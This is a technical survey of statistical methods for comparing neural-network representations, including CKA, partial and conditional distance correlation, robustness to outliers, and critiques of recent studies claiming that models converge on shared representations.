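When a researcher compares two models with the same third model on the same prompts, the two scores share part of their error. To test whether one model is closer to the third, the researcher should jackknife the difference between the scores. Checking whether the scores' separate confidence intervals overlap ignores the shared error and can miss a real difference.

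## Significant scores produced by shared inputs or a few extreme points

A permutation test can rule out chance as the explanation for a high score, but it can't show what produced it. Two models given the same prompts may have a high score only because both encode prompt length or topic. A score can also come almost entirely from one or two unusual prompts, or from a few directions with very large variance.

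### Shared inputs

Two language models that both place long prompts far from short ones will produce a small p-value even if they have nothing else in common. Rejecting independence is correct, but it is a weak finding about two models that read the same prompts. Shuffling within groups of similar prompts helps if the researcher knows the groups, but length and wording vary continuously, so prompts don't divide neatly into groups.

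In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) used linear CKA to compare the first-layer activations of image classifiers on 20 small photographs from CIFAR-10. The score was 0.95 between a ResNet-18 pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. It was higher, at 0.99, between two networks made by adding strong random noise to every weight of the pretrained one.

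The random networks score high because even a layer with random weights tends to give similar activations to similar images. Both kernel matrices then resemble the matrix of similarities between the images. Small-sample inflation may also raise the scores, since there were only 20 images.

Klabunde and colleagues list related problems. When images in a data set contain pixels that give away the class, the location of those pixels affects RSA scores between models. CKA can overestimate similarity when features often occur together in the inputs. Scores for the same models also change when the inputs come from a different distribution.

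### Regressing out input similarity

Cui and colleagues correct for the inputs in four steps:

1. Compute a kernel matrix K₀ from the inputs themselves. For images and a linear kernel, its entries are dot products of pixel values.
2. Use least squares to find the multiple of K₀ that best fits the first model's kernel matrix K, and subtract it. Do the same for the second model's matrix L.
3. The remainders can have negative eigenvalues, which a kernel matrix can't have, so set those to zero.
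4. Compute CKA from the two results.

In the example above, the corrected score was 0.72 for the trained pair and 0.43 for the random pair.

Cui and colleagues ran a larger experiment to test whether the correction helps tell trained networks from random ones. They trained 50 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from scratch and compared each with the ImageNet network, block by block. They counted a pair as detected if its score exceeded the upper end of the 95% interval for pairs of random networks. They made the random networks by either adding noise to the ImageNet network's weights or permuting the weights within each layer. The table shows the share of the 50 pairs detected.

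| Block | CKA, noise | CKA, permuted | Corrected, noise | Corrected, permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Blocks 6 to 8 gave almost no detections with either score. Deep layers trained on different data may be no more alike than random ones, or the scores may fail to detect what they share.

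The random networks are a useful control for claims about what training produces, because they show how high two untrained models score when given the same inputs. A shuffled pairing is much less relevant to such claims, since it shows how high two models score when given unrelated inputs.

The correction removes only the similarity that K₀ measures, so two photographs of dogs with very different pixels still count as similar if both models group them together. It also assumes that input similarity has a linear effect, although Cui and colleagues found that adding higher powers of it hardly improved the fit in a ResNet-18. Setting negative eigenvalues to zero can give a positive score to remainders that have no overlap, so a corrected score of 0.43 may partly reflect this step. The estimator also keeps each input's comparison with itself, which is the main source of small-sample bias.

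Prompts have no pixels to compare, so a researcher comparing language models has to choose what K₀ measures, such as length, shared words or topic. Computing K₀ from a third model's embeddings would remove much of the similarity in wording and topic, but it could also remove the structure the researcher wants to study.

### Partial distance correlation

*Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities* (Székely and Rizzo, 2014) had already applied the same idea to distances. Partial distance correlation measures how closely the distances in X and Y agree after subtracting from each the part that can be predicted from the distances in a third table, Z. In the running example, Z could contain the length of each prompt.

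The calculation starts with the U-centred distance matrices A\*, B\* and C\* of X, Y and Z. Write (A\* · C\*) for the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by n(n − 3). The part of A\* that C\* does not account for is

A\* − [(A\* · C\*) / (C\* · C\*)] C\*

and the corresponding expression with B\* gives the remainder for Y. Partial distance correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two remainders. If R is the bias-corrected estimate of dCor², this cosine equals

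[R(X, Y) − R(X, Z) R(Y, Z)] / √[(1 − R(X, Z)²)(1 − R(Y, Z)²)]

This has the same form as the classical partial correlation coefficient. If R is 0.5 between the two models and 0.6 between each model and Z, the result is (0.5 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36), or about 0.22. If R between the models were 0.36, the result would be 0.

Székely and Rizzo needed U-centring both to remove bias and to ensure that subtracting one centred distance matrix from another leaves a matrix that corresponds to a set of points. Subtracting ordinary double-centred matrices usually does not. After U-centring, the remainder is always the U-centred distance matrix of some n points in at most n − 2 dimensions, so partial distance covariance is an ordinary unbiased distance covariance between two constructed sets of points.

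In *On the Versatile Uses of Partial Distance Correlation in Deep Learning*, Zhen, Meng and colleagues (2022) applied the measure to vision networks. To find what one network had learned that another had not, they removed the second network's distances from the first's and compared the remainder with a third set of distances.

Zhen and colleagues also used plain distance correlation to train networks to differ. They trained one classifier normally, then trained a second of the same design with a penalty on the dCor between the two networks' features just before the last layer. The aim was to stop adversarial examples, images altered to fool the first network, from also fooling the second. The experiments used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, trained for 200 epochs in batches of 128, and four other designs on ImageNet. They report that the penalty prevented this transfer to some extent.

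The penalty uses the plug-in estimate on each batch. In a batch of 128 images, even unrelated features with an effective dimension of 50 would have an estimated squared dCor of about 0.61. Training could therefore reduce the penalty partly by concentrating the features' variance in fewer directions, without making the networks less dependent.

### Why a partial score of zero is not conditional independence

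X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, once Z is known, X adds no information about Y. For single columns that are jointly normal, a classical partial correlation of zero implies conditional independence. A partial distance correlation of zero does not, because subtracting a multiple of Z's distances does not remove all of Z's influence.

In *On independence testing using the (partial) distance correlation*, Kontemeniotis, Vargiakakis and Tsagris (2025) tested how much this matters. They drew independent columns X and Y from 15 pairs of distributions, with 1,000 repetitions per setting and a 5% significance level. When Z was unrelated to both columns, the permutation test for partial distance correlation gave false positives about 5% of the time, as it should.

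They then added the same Z to both X and Y, so that X and Y were related only through Z. In the 12 pairs without the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, the false-positive rate was between 0.14 and 0.20 with 50 rows, and between 0.56 and 0.65 with 10,000. The false-positive rate of the classical partial correlation stayed near 0.05 in these pairs.

The likely cause is that distances in X have a curved relation to distances in Z. When two values of Z are close, the distance between the corresponding values of X comes mostly from X's own variation. When they are far apart, it is nearly the same as the distance in Z. Subtracting a straight-line multiple of the Z distances therefore leaves a similar curve in the distances for both X and Y. More data makes this similarity easier to detect, which fits the rising error rate.

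The test also missed real conditional dependence. When X and Y were independent but both influenced Z, so that knowing Z made them dependent, the power stayed close to 5% for 50 to 500 rows. A partial distance correlation is therefore not good evidence for or against conditional independence, whether or not it is significant.

Conditional distance correlation targets conditional independence directly, by measuring dependence among rows with similar values of Z. The obvious calculation needs memory proportional to n³. *DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2026) reduces this to n² with an exact rearrangement, and uses the method to train networks whose predictions do not depend on known biases in the data. With 200 prompts, memory is not a problem, but there may be too few similar prompts. The method works only if the data vary enough at each value of Z, so it suits a simple control such as length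 better than a table with hundreds of columns.

Conditional independence is also the wrong thing to test if Z identifies the whole prompt. X and Y are constant once the prompt is known, so any two models with fixed weights are conditionally independent, however similar they are.

A high partial score can mean that two models select the same input features, which is often what the researcher wants to know. Suppose the inputs vary equally in two independent directions, and both models respond only to the first. Linear CKA is 1 between the models and 0.71 between each model and the inputs. With these values, the partial formula gives (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 1, and the correction of Cui and colleagues also gives 1. This result is sensible because both models keep the same half of the input.

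### One extreme row

A single prompt can produce a high score if it lies far from all the others in both models. In *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data* (2019), Raymaekers and Rousseeuw generated 100,000 points with independent normal coordinates and replaced one point with an outlier at (a, a). As a increased, dCor rose from about 0 to nearly 1. An outlier can also hide a relationship. With 99,999 points where y = x and one outlier at (a, 0), dCor fell from 1 to nearly 0 as a increased.

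*Is Distance Correlation Robust?* (Leyder, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2024) explains how this happens. An outlier at distance s in both columns adds about 4s²/n² to the squared distance covariance and to both terms in the denominator. If s is large enough, these additions outweigh everything else and the ratio approaches 1. A single outlier, a share of 1/n, is therefore enough to ruin the estimate. Earlier work described distance correlation as naturally robust, which is true in the sense that a vanishingly small fraction of outliers has a bounded effect, but this offers little protection in a sample of fixed size.

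The outlier has to be very far away to dominate the score. For independent normal columns, the formula implies that squared dCor reaches 0.5 when the outlier is about 0.32n standard deviations from the centre, which is 63 for 200 points and 32,000 for 100,000. A much closer outlier can produce a significant result. With 200 points, an outlier about 9 standard deviations out in both columns would roughly double the squared distance covariance expected from unrelated data. In simulations by Leyder and colleagues with 200 rows of otherwise independent data, a single outlier made the permutation test reject independence much more often. The effect was largest for normal data, because an outlier is less unusual in heavy-tailed data.

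Shuffling does not prevent this problem. A random order puts the two extreme values back in the same row only 1 time in 200 on average, so nearly all shuffled scores lack the outlier's contribution.

An extreme point inflates linear CKA more when the data have several dimensions. For two unrelated tables with 200 prompts and an effective dimension of 50, the baseline plug-in CKA is 0.20. It rises to nearly 0.6 if one prompt is six times as far from the average as a typical prompt in both models. An empty prompt or one in an unusual script might have this effect.

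Most of the inflation comes from the outlier's comparison with itself. After double centring, its diagonal entry is about −2s, and squaring it and dividing by n² gives the 4s²/n² above. The bias-corrected estimate leaves out the diagonal, and U-centring also cancels any amount that one row adds equally to all its distances. Székely and Rizzo note that a U-centred matrix is entirely zero if all but one of the points are identical. A single distant row therefore has little effect on the bias-corrected dCor².

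Two outlying rows can still inflate the coefficient if they lie close together, because the distance between them is small while their distances to the other rows are large. With 200 rows of otherwise independent normal data, two neighbouring outliers about 44 standard deviations out would raise even the corrected coefficient to about 0.5. Near-duplicate prompts of an unusual kind are therefore a greater risk than a single odd prompt.

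### A few dominant directions

Extreme points also make CKA a poor guide to whether two networks behave alike. In *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity in Deep Learning* (2022), Davari, Horoi and colleagues showed that CKA can change greatly while a network's behaviour changes little. In the full paper, *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, they modified a network's layers to reach CKA scores chosen in advance. According to Klabunde and colleagues' summary, this had almost no effect on what the network did.

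For example, suppose we copy a table of 200 prompts with an effective dimension of 50, and in the copy we move 10 random prompts a long way in a direction that has no effect on the rest of the network. The outputs don't change, but the new direction accounts for most of the variance, so the copy's kernel matrix mainly reflects which 10 prompts moved. Linear CKA between the original and the copy falls from 1 towards about 0.03. Moving the same 10 prompts in this way in two unrelated models would raise their CKA towards 1.

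Real language models also have very strong directions. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, studied 21 models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 1,012 sentences in ten languages and measured how similarly it represented a sentence and its translations. They then fine-tuned each model on English data for five tasks and tested it in other languages, to see whether the similarity scores predicted how well the training transferred.

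CKA lay between 0.58 and 0.73 for all 21 models, and its rank correlation with transfer was only 0.14. A score based on how often a token's five nearest neighbours came from other languages had a correlation of 0.90, and was the only one of the four scores tested to predict transfer within model families. With just five families, the exact ranking of the scores is uncertain, but the gap between CKA and the neighbour-based score is large.

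Holmström and colleagues argue that CKA fails because activations crowd into a narrow cone (anisotropy), and the cone's shared direction inflates the score. In the layers where languages overlapped most, the average cosine between two random activations was between 0.86 and 0.99. But CKA centres the data, which removes any shift that all activations share, so the shared direction can't be the whole explanation.

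Another form of anisotropy does survive centring. In many of the models, two principal components accounted for 98% of the variance at the layer with the most overlap, so the effective dimension there was at most about 2.1. Linear CKA weights directions by their squared variance, so all the remaining directions together contributed less than 0.1% of the total weight. Yet at such layers, a linear probe could identify the language with 96% to 99% accuracy from the remaining directions, but only at chance level from the dominant ones. If averaging tokens into sentences leaves the variance this concentrated, linear CKA barely reflects how the model separates languages.

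Dominant directions do not explain every score. OPT-6.7B, a model trained mainly on English, needed 3,477 components to reach 98% of the variance, but its CKA was 0.58. Shared inputs may be part of the reason, since a sentence and its translation tend to have similar lengths and contain the same names and numbers.

### Standardising, ranking, clipping and leaving out rows

Several simple steps reduce the influence of extreme rows or directions. Each also changes what the score measures.

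| Step | What it changes | Question the score then addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Divide each column by its standard deviation | All columns have equal variance | Do the tables agree if every neuron counts equally? |
| Replace each column's values with their ranks | Only the order within each column remains | Do they agree apart from the sizes of the gaps? |
| Clip large values, or compress them with a smooth curve | Extreme values have limited influence | Do they agree on typical prompts? |
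| Centre the table and scale each row to length 1 | Every prompt is equally far from the centre | Do they agree on directions, ignoring magnitude? |
| Remove the strongest principal components | Weaker directions gain influence | Do they agree outside the dominant directions? |
| Leave out one row or group at a time | The sample changes slightly | Does the result depend on those prompts? |

Standardising stops a few neurons from dominating the score, but a few extreme rows still can. With 200 rows, one value can lie up to 14 standard deviations from its column's mean. Standardising also gives more weight to neurons that hardly vary, whose activations may be mostly noise.

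Replacing each column's values with their ranks limits outliers much more strongly. A row with the highest value in every column is then only about 1.7 times as far from the centre as a typical row. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw suggest subtracting each column's median, dividing by a measure of spread that resists outliers, and applying the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth curve that levels off at −1 and 1. For normally distributed columns, this limits the same ratio to about 1.6.

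The hyperbolic tangent never gives two different values the same result, so a population dCor of zero still implies independence. But hard clipping makes all values beyond the cut-off equal, so it erases any dependence found only among them.

Compressing extreme values can also increase power. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw simulated 100 rows of very heavy-tailed data in which only one column of X was related to Y. At a significance level of 10%, the power of ordinary dCor fell to about 0.3 with 8 columns in each table. When the extreme values were compressed first, power began to fall only at about 17 columns.

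Like the pairwise scores discussed earlier, all these column-by-column steps depend on the choice of axes, so a table and its rotated copy may no longer have a dCor of 1 after one of them. For activations, scaling whole rows is often better because it gives the same result after any rotation. Whichever step is used, the null baseline and the shuffled scores have to be computed from the transformed data.

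Comparing scores before and after a transformation that pulls distant values back towards the centre shows whether the dependence comes mainly from a few extreme points. Leyder and colleagues did this for 7,129 genes in 38 leukaemia patients, measuring how strongly each gene's activity depended on the type of leukaemia. For most genes the two scores were close, and for one of the most strongly related genes the squared dCor was 0.418 before and 0.414 after. For another gene, the score fell sharply, to below 0.05. Several patients, all with the same type of leukaemia, had extreme values for this gene. These values might be errors or a real sign of the disease, so discarding the higher score automatically would be a mistake.

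Leaving out rows is the simplest check, and the jackknife already computes the scores it needs. In the CKA example above, leaving out the extreme prompt would lower the plug-in score from nearly 0.6 to 0.20, while leaving out any other prompt would hardly change it. The jackknife standard error would be about 0.4, a clear warning. But the check can fail if there are two extreme prompts, because the plug-in score stays high when only one of them is missing. Similar prompts should therefore be left out together.

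## Comparing representations across models: what the studies found

Researchers have used these scores mainly to argue that neural networks grow more alike as they become more capable. The strength of the evidence depends on the score, the number of inputs and how similar any two models would appear just because they received the same inputs.

### The convergence claim

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different designs, training data and objectives converge on a shared statistical model of reality. In their main test, they took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, gave each image to a vision model and its caption to a language model, and checked whether the two models arranged the pairs alike. They measured this by neighbour overlap, using ten neighbours per pair. They compared the models layer by layer and kept the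 highest score. Language models that predicted text better had more overlap with vision models.

The trend was clear only for neighbour overlap. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) note in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh and colleagues reported a very weak trend for CKA, even between models of the same modality.

The overlap is also modest in absolute terms. On 1,024 pairs from the same collection, Wang and colleagues measured an overlap of 15% between the language model Qwen3-14B and the vision model DINOv2, using the best of several ways to extract a representation. This is about 15 times the overlap expected between unrelated models (10/1,023, or about 1%), but eight or nine of every ten neighbours still differ.

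### What remains after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs). They calibrated every score, accounting for the search over layers, and then correlated each score with the language models' capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
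| Neighbour overlap | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |
| CKNNA | About 0.87 | About 0.87 |

CKNNA is a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the apparent convergence in global measures came largely from the higher chance scores of wider and deeper models. After correcting for chance, they still find growing agreement about which inputs are neighbours, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, because models with identical geometry must have the same neighbours, but not the reverse. Video encoders gave a similar result. Calibrated CKA showed no trend, and neighbour overlap rose with the language model's capability, though only for the two largest of four encoders.

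These results do not rule out a global trend. If each of the 12 language models counts once, a correlation of 0.45 has a p-value of about 0.14, so the data are compatible with no trend and also with a fairly strong one. Calibration also removed the trend in debiased CKA, and differences in baselines can't be the reason. Until someone explains that drop, the raw debiased CKA trend of 0.65 is some evidence for global convergence.

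Bangachev and colleagues offer another reason why wider models score higher. They describe each representation as a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the input, plus noise. A wider layer has room for directions that are closer to perpendicular, so the attributes interfere less and the similarities between inputs come closer to a signal that all models share. They used sparse autoencoders to extract such directions from 30 models and found less overlap between them in wider models. The raw embeddings did not become closer to perpendicular as width increased, which they take as evidence against an explanation based on random high-dimensional data.

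This explanation is compatible with a rising baseline. Shuffling real activations measures the chance level without assuming that the activations behave like random numbers, and any real benefit of width would appear as a score above that level. The model of Bangachev and colleagues also suggests why neighbours might agree when distances do not. Two inputs that share many attributes should be close in any good model, but each model can weight the attributes differently.

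### Neighbours, spanning trees and distances

You and colleagues objected that neighbour overlap and CKA differ both in scale, local or global, and in whether the sizes of distances matter. To separate these differences, they introduced a score that is global but ignores sizes. They found each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects all 1,024 inputs, and counted how many of the 1,023 links the two models' trees share.

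On the same 204 pairs, every calibrated score for neighbour overlap and tree overlap was significant, and both measures generally rose with capability. You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, even beyond local neighbourhoods.

However, much of the tree is local. It always links each input to its nearest neighbour, because that is the input's shortest link. Each link can join at most two inputs to their nearest neighbours, so nearest-neighbour links make up at least half the tree. Shi and colleagues found that tree overlap on these pairs mostly repeats the overlap of single nearest neighbours. The models shared more of the other links than chance would predict, but with no established trend in model size. The rank correlation of 0.968 that You and colleagues found between tree overlap and neighbour overlap fits this interpretation. There is therefore good evidence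 of agreement beyond nearest neighbours, but not of convergence there.

You and colleagues also tested whether the models agree on distances. They rescaled each model's distances and gave every shared link a weight of

exp(−|log(a/b)| / τ)

where a and b are the link's lengths in the two models and τ sets the tolerance. A mismatch of 10% gives a weight of 0.39 when τ is 0.1 and almost 0 when τ is 0.01. The table shows how much of the original calibrated score remained.

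| τ | Neighbour overlap | Tree overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores have to fall as τ shrinks, so the decline alone is not evidence of poor agreement. You et al. put more weight on how the scores changed with model capability, and that trend also flattened. They found the same pattern with a different definition of distance and in 143 pairs of video and text models.

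The percentages look more favourable if mismatches follow an exponential distribution. All three values for neighbour overlap then imply an average mismatch of about 16%, which is fairly close agreement. Some of that agreement may be trivial, because distances to near neighbours can fall in a narrow range in any model. Comparing the lengths of links that match by chance in shuffled data would show how much of it is trivial.

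We can learn little from the results at the strictest setting, τ = 0.0001. At that level, 89.7% of model pairs were still significant for neighbour overlap, compared with 40.2% for tree overlap. You and colleagues interpret this gap as a difference between local and global agreement, but it may come from the tree having fewer links. If a tenth of all neighbours matched, there would be about 1,000 shared neighbour relations, and with an average mismatch of 16%, their weights would add up to only about 0.6. The tree has a tenth as many links, so its total would be about 0.06. Noise could also hide a real trend in scores that depend on so few matches.

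### More inputs and better captions

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the number of image–text pairs from 1,024 to a million. With a small, fixed number of neighbours, the tendency of more capable language models to align better with vision models became much weaker.

The larger collection makes the test harder. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 inputs, but the closest 0.001% of a million. Comparing the closest 1% of a million would take about 10,000 neighbours. A caption such as "a church in winter" may be enough to separate churches from bridges, but not to pick out the ten most similar photographs among thousands of churches. Shi and colleagues prove that adding inputs while keeping the number of neighbours fixed shrinks the radius of the neighbourhood around each input, so the fall in overlap is at least partly an effect of scale. The results can be reconciled if vision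 and language models agree on broad groupings but much less on fine distinctions.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues in newer models as long as the captions are clean and informative. It also reports that a vision model and a language model trained separately can align better than models trained explicitly to match images with text, but still align far less than two models of the same modality.

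Measured alignment depends on the inputs even when they are single words. Bangachev and colleagues found that representations from language models and text-embedding models align more closely for common words than for rare ones. Their results suggest that the noise in a word's representation shrinks with the square root of its frequency, as sampling error does with sample size. Two studies that use different inputs can therefore report different alignment for the same models.

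### Distance correlation in two recent studies

Studies in the convergence debate have mostly used CKA and neighbour overlap, but two recent ones include distance correlation. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared models with each other. *Do Models Hear Like Us?* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared models with recordings of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG).

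| | Scientific models | Audio models and EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 59, for molecules, materials, proteins and text | 12 audio language models |
| One row | A molecule, material or protein | One moment in a spoken sentence |
| Number of rows | 50,000 per data set, but 1,000 in the main dCor plot | The number of audio tokens in the sentence |
| Columns | Width of the last hidden layer; the list of models gives only parameter counts | 20 principal components |
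| Estimator | Plug-in | Plug-in |
| Comparison with chance | No shuffled dCor in the main text | 500 free shuffles of the moments |

### Scientific models

Edamadaka and colleagues found that models that predict energies more accurately have representations closer to those of the most accurate model. They measured this similarity with CKNNA for materials and with distance correlation for 1,000 small molecules from the QM9 dataset. They infer from this that scientific models are converging on a common representation of matter.

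Small-sample bias should hardly affect the comparisons with 50,000 structures. Even with an effective dimension of 100, the approximation given earlier yields a dCor of about 0.09 for unrelated tables. With 1,000 structures, the dCor would be 0.53 at the same effective dimension and 0.14 at an effective dimension of 5.

The study estimates intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of variables needed to describe the data, but does not report effective dimension. The estimates were about 5 for QM9 and 8 to 10 for the materials and larger molecules. These low values are reassuring, but they don't guarantee a low effective dimension, because data with a low intrinsic dimension can curve through many directions. For example, a dataset could have the columns cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on up to sin 50t, with t spread evenly around the circle. Its intrinsic dimension is 1, because t determines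 every column, but its effective dimension is 100. A shuffled baseline for the 1,000 molecules would remove the uncertainty and would be easy to compute.

A bigger concern is that shared training data may partly explain why the more accurate models tend to be more similar to UMA Medium, the reference model for materials. This is an inference that the study did not test. Edamadaka and colleagues found that, on familiar materials, models trained on the same data resemble each other more than models with the same architecture do. UMA Medium was trained on OMat24, which also supplied the test structures, so other models trained on OMat24 are likely both to predict its energies well and to resemble UMA Medium. Many of the models are also variants of one another, including eleven versions of Equiformer V2 and eight of Orb V3, so the plots contain fewer independent cases than points.

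Models with similar representations did not always perform well. On OMol25, a collection of larger molecules unfamiliar to most of the models, nearly all of them performed poorly, yet their dCor scores with each other were high. Edamadaka and colleagues explain this as a collapse onto a representation that lacks important information. The high scores could also come from the shared inputs. If these molecules vary widely in chemical composition, even a poor model may separate them by composition, which would produce similar distances in every model. Scores from untrained networks with the same architectures would help distinguish these explanations.

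The study also incorrectly describes one embedding as becoming a monotonic function of the other as dCor approaches 1. A dCor of 1 requires one embedding to be a shifted, rotated and rescaled copy of the other, which is why the monotonic cubic relation discussed earlier had a dCor below 1. "Monotonic" also has no standard meaning for vectors with many entries. A dCor very close to 1 would therefore be stronger evidence of convergence than this description implies.

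Their values are hard to compare with others because the printed formula leaves out the final square root and they divided each embedding by its largest entry, which depends on the choice of axes.

### Audio models and brain recordings

Yang and colleagues used EEG recordings from 49 people who listened to a chapter of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 19 people who listened to other natural speech. For each sentence, they matched the EEG signal to the times of the model's audio tokens, so each token gave one row in both tables. Each model's best layer had a dCor between 0.30 and 0.47 on the *Alice* recordings and between 0.33 and 0.57 on the others. All the permutation tests were significant at the 5% level.

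Those tests are not good evidence of alignment, because the rows are successive moments in time. Brain activity and model activations both tend to change gradually, and shuffling the rows of such series freely makes the shuffled scores too low.

The effect can be large. Suppose two unrelated series each have 200 time points, five equally active directions, and a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive time points that fades steadily over longer gaps. The 200 time points then carry about as much information as 21 independent rows. Plug-in linear CKA would average about 0.19 in the original order but only 0.02 after the time points were shuffled freely, so the test would usually give a significant result even though the series are unrelated. The linear CKA scores that Yang and colleagues report for *Alice* range from 0.18 to 0.28. The test can't rule out that those scores are due to chance,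 although the real correlations over time may be weaker than in this example.

Two details in the study suggest that the problem is real. The study describes the EEG distance matrix as smooth and banded, as one would expect from a slowly changing signal. For one sentence, it also reports a correlation of 0.222 between the EEG and model distance matrices, with a p-value of about 10⁻²⁵². A p-value that small implies that the calculation treated about 23,000 pairs of moments as independent, although the pairs come from only a little over 200 moments.

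Yang and colleagues also found that models that did best on dCor and CKA often did poorly on rank-based RSA. They interpret this as two different kinds of alignment, but small-sample bias may explain it. Rank-based RSA leaves out the diagonal, so it lacks the upward bias of plug-in dCor and CKA. A model that divides speech into fewer tokens has fewer rows, which raises its baseline dCor and CKA. With five effective directions and independent rows, unrelated tables would have a dCor of about 0.30 with 200 tokens and 0.41 with 100.

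Two versions of the Ultravox model fit this explanation. They had the highest dCor of all the models on both sets of recordings and the lowest Spearman RSA. Their dCor scores differed by at most 0.003, although one uses a language model with 8 billion parameters and the other uses one with 1 billion. The scores may be so close because both versions divide speech into tokens at the same rate, which a comparison of token counts could test.

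Sentences with negative emotional tone, as estimated from their sound, also had higher dCor and CKA but lower rank-based scores. Yang and colleagues suggest that negative emotion strengthens broad dependence while disrupting finer geometry. The same bias could produce this result if the negative sentences were shorter. Average sentence length ranged from 4.7 to 11.8 seconds across the three main groups that the study formed by speech rhythm and sound.

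Debiased scores would remove the effect of token counts, but not the effect of gradual change. To account for gradual change, one could use the random shifts described earlier, or pair the EEG with the model's activations for a different sentence cut to the same length.

### Averaged tokens and added noise

Wang and colleagues show that the choice of estimator can change a conclusion even with 1,024 inputs. They prompted Qwen3-14B to imagine the scene each caption described, recorded its final-layer activations over the next 128 tokens, and compared these with DINOv2's representation of the image. Averaging the activations over all 128 tokens gave a debiased CKA of 0.41, compared with 0.29 for the best single token and 0.18 for the average over the prompt's tokens.

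The noise test checked whether averaging could raise the score artificially. Adding noise to the averaged activations raised plug-in CKA, even with shuffled pairs, but did not raise debiased CKA. Debiased CKA was higher for the original average than for the noisy versions only when the pairs matched.

Noise spread evenly over thousands of columns raises the effective dimension, which would explain the difference. With 1,024 rows and an effective dimension of 50 in both tables, plug-in linear CKA has a baseline of about 0.05. If noise raises one table's effective dimension to 500, the baseline becomes 0.12. A researcher using the plug-in estimate could conclude that adding noise made a language model's representation more like a vision model's.

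The test rules out one artefact but does not show why averaging helps. Wang and colleagues argue that different tokens carry complementary information about the scene. Averaging would also help if each token carried the same information plus its own noise, and this explanation is also consistent with the lower scores after noise was added to matching pairs. Their other results fit complementary information somewhat better. In a set of images with several captions for different regions, combining the representations of three regions gave a higher score than using any one region.

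### Do the scores track what models do?

Similarity between two representations matters more if it predicts similar behaviour. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed a way to test this in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*. A good measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a model can do, such as removing information that a classifier needs, but not to changes that don't, such as a different random starting point. CKA changed too little when they removed low-variance directions, while the older Procrustes distance did comparatively well.

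CKA is insensitive to the loss of low-variance directions because it weights each direction by its squared variance. Suppose a table has 100 directions with variances of 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on to 1/100. If we delete the 90 weakest directions, linear CKA between the original and the reduced table is still 0.97. Yet a model whose task depends on one of the deleted directions could fail completely.

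CKA can also be low when two models contain exactly the same information. *Contravariance Theory* proves that two representations can predict each other perfectly by linear regression while their CKA tends to zero. For example, if two models encode the same two independent features, with variances of 1 and 0.01 in the first model and 0.01 and 1 in the second, their linear CKA is 0.02. A linear CKA close to 1 does guarantee accurate linear prediction, but predictions that are accurate on average can still miss weak directions that matter for behaviour.

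The evidence from real models is mixed. Among the scientific models, greater similarity to the best model generally went with lower prediction errors. MACE-OFF was an exception. It predicted the energies of small molecules well but had a low dCor with the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suspect that it generalises poorly, and note that Orb V3 substantially outperforms it on a broader set of molecules. Similarity scores might help identify such cases in advance, as well as describe representations, but one example is not enough to establish that.

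*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) tests whether CKA between two language models is related to how they behave when they interact. The trends were consistent across linear and Gaussian CKA, plug-in and unbiased estimates, and two ways of combining scores from different layers. Because the plug-in and unbiased estimates agreed, small-sample bias probably did not produce the trends.

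The effect of shared origin is harder to rule out in any such study. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, which could make both their representations and their behaviour alike without one explaining the other. A score that predicts behaviour across all pairs of models may therefore fail to do so among models of the same family. In the multilingual comparison by Holmström and colleagues, only the neighbour-based score still predicted behaviour within families.

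## Comparing attribution patterns across models

Two models can have similar representations of the same prompts and still rely on different words, components or training examples for their answers. Comparing attributions tests for this difference more directly than comparing representations. No published studies appear to apply dCor or HSIC to attributions from different models. The closest studies use ordinary correlation, or use CKA to compare attribution methods rather than models.

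### What the table contains

An attribution table has one row per prompt and one column for each item scored. The columns can be input features, attention heads (the parallel units that move information between tokens), learned features such as those of a sparse autoencoder, or training examples. Each column has to mean the same thing in every row. Attention heads always meet this condition, but word positions meet it only if the prompts share a template, because the fifth word of one free-form prompt need not correspond to the fifth word of another.

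Different models rarely have matching attention heads. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ranks 157 components of GPT-2 and 1,057 of Llama 3.1 8B. These totals are consistent with counting every head (144 and 1,024), one component per layer (12 and 32), and one more per model. Distance correlation and HSIC are suited to comparing attribution patterns across such models because they need only the distances or similarities between prompts within each model.

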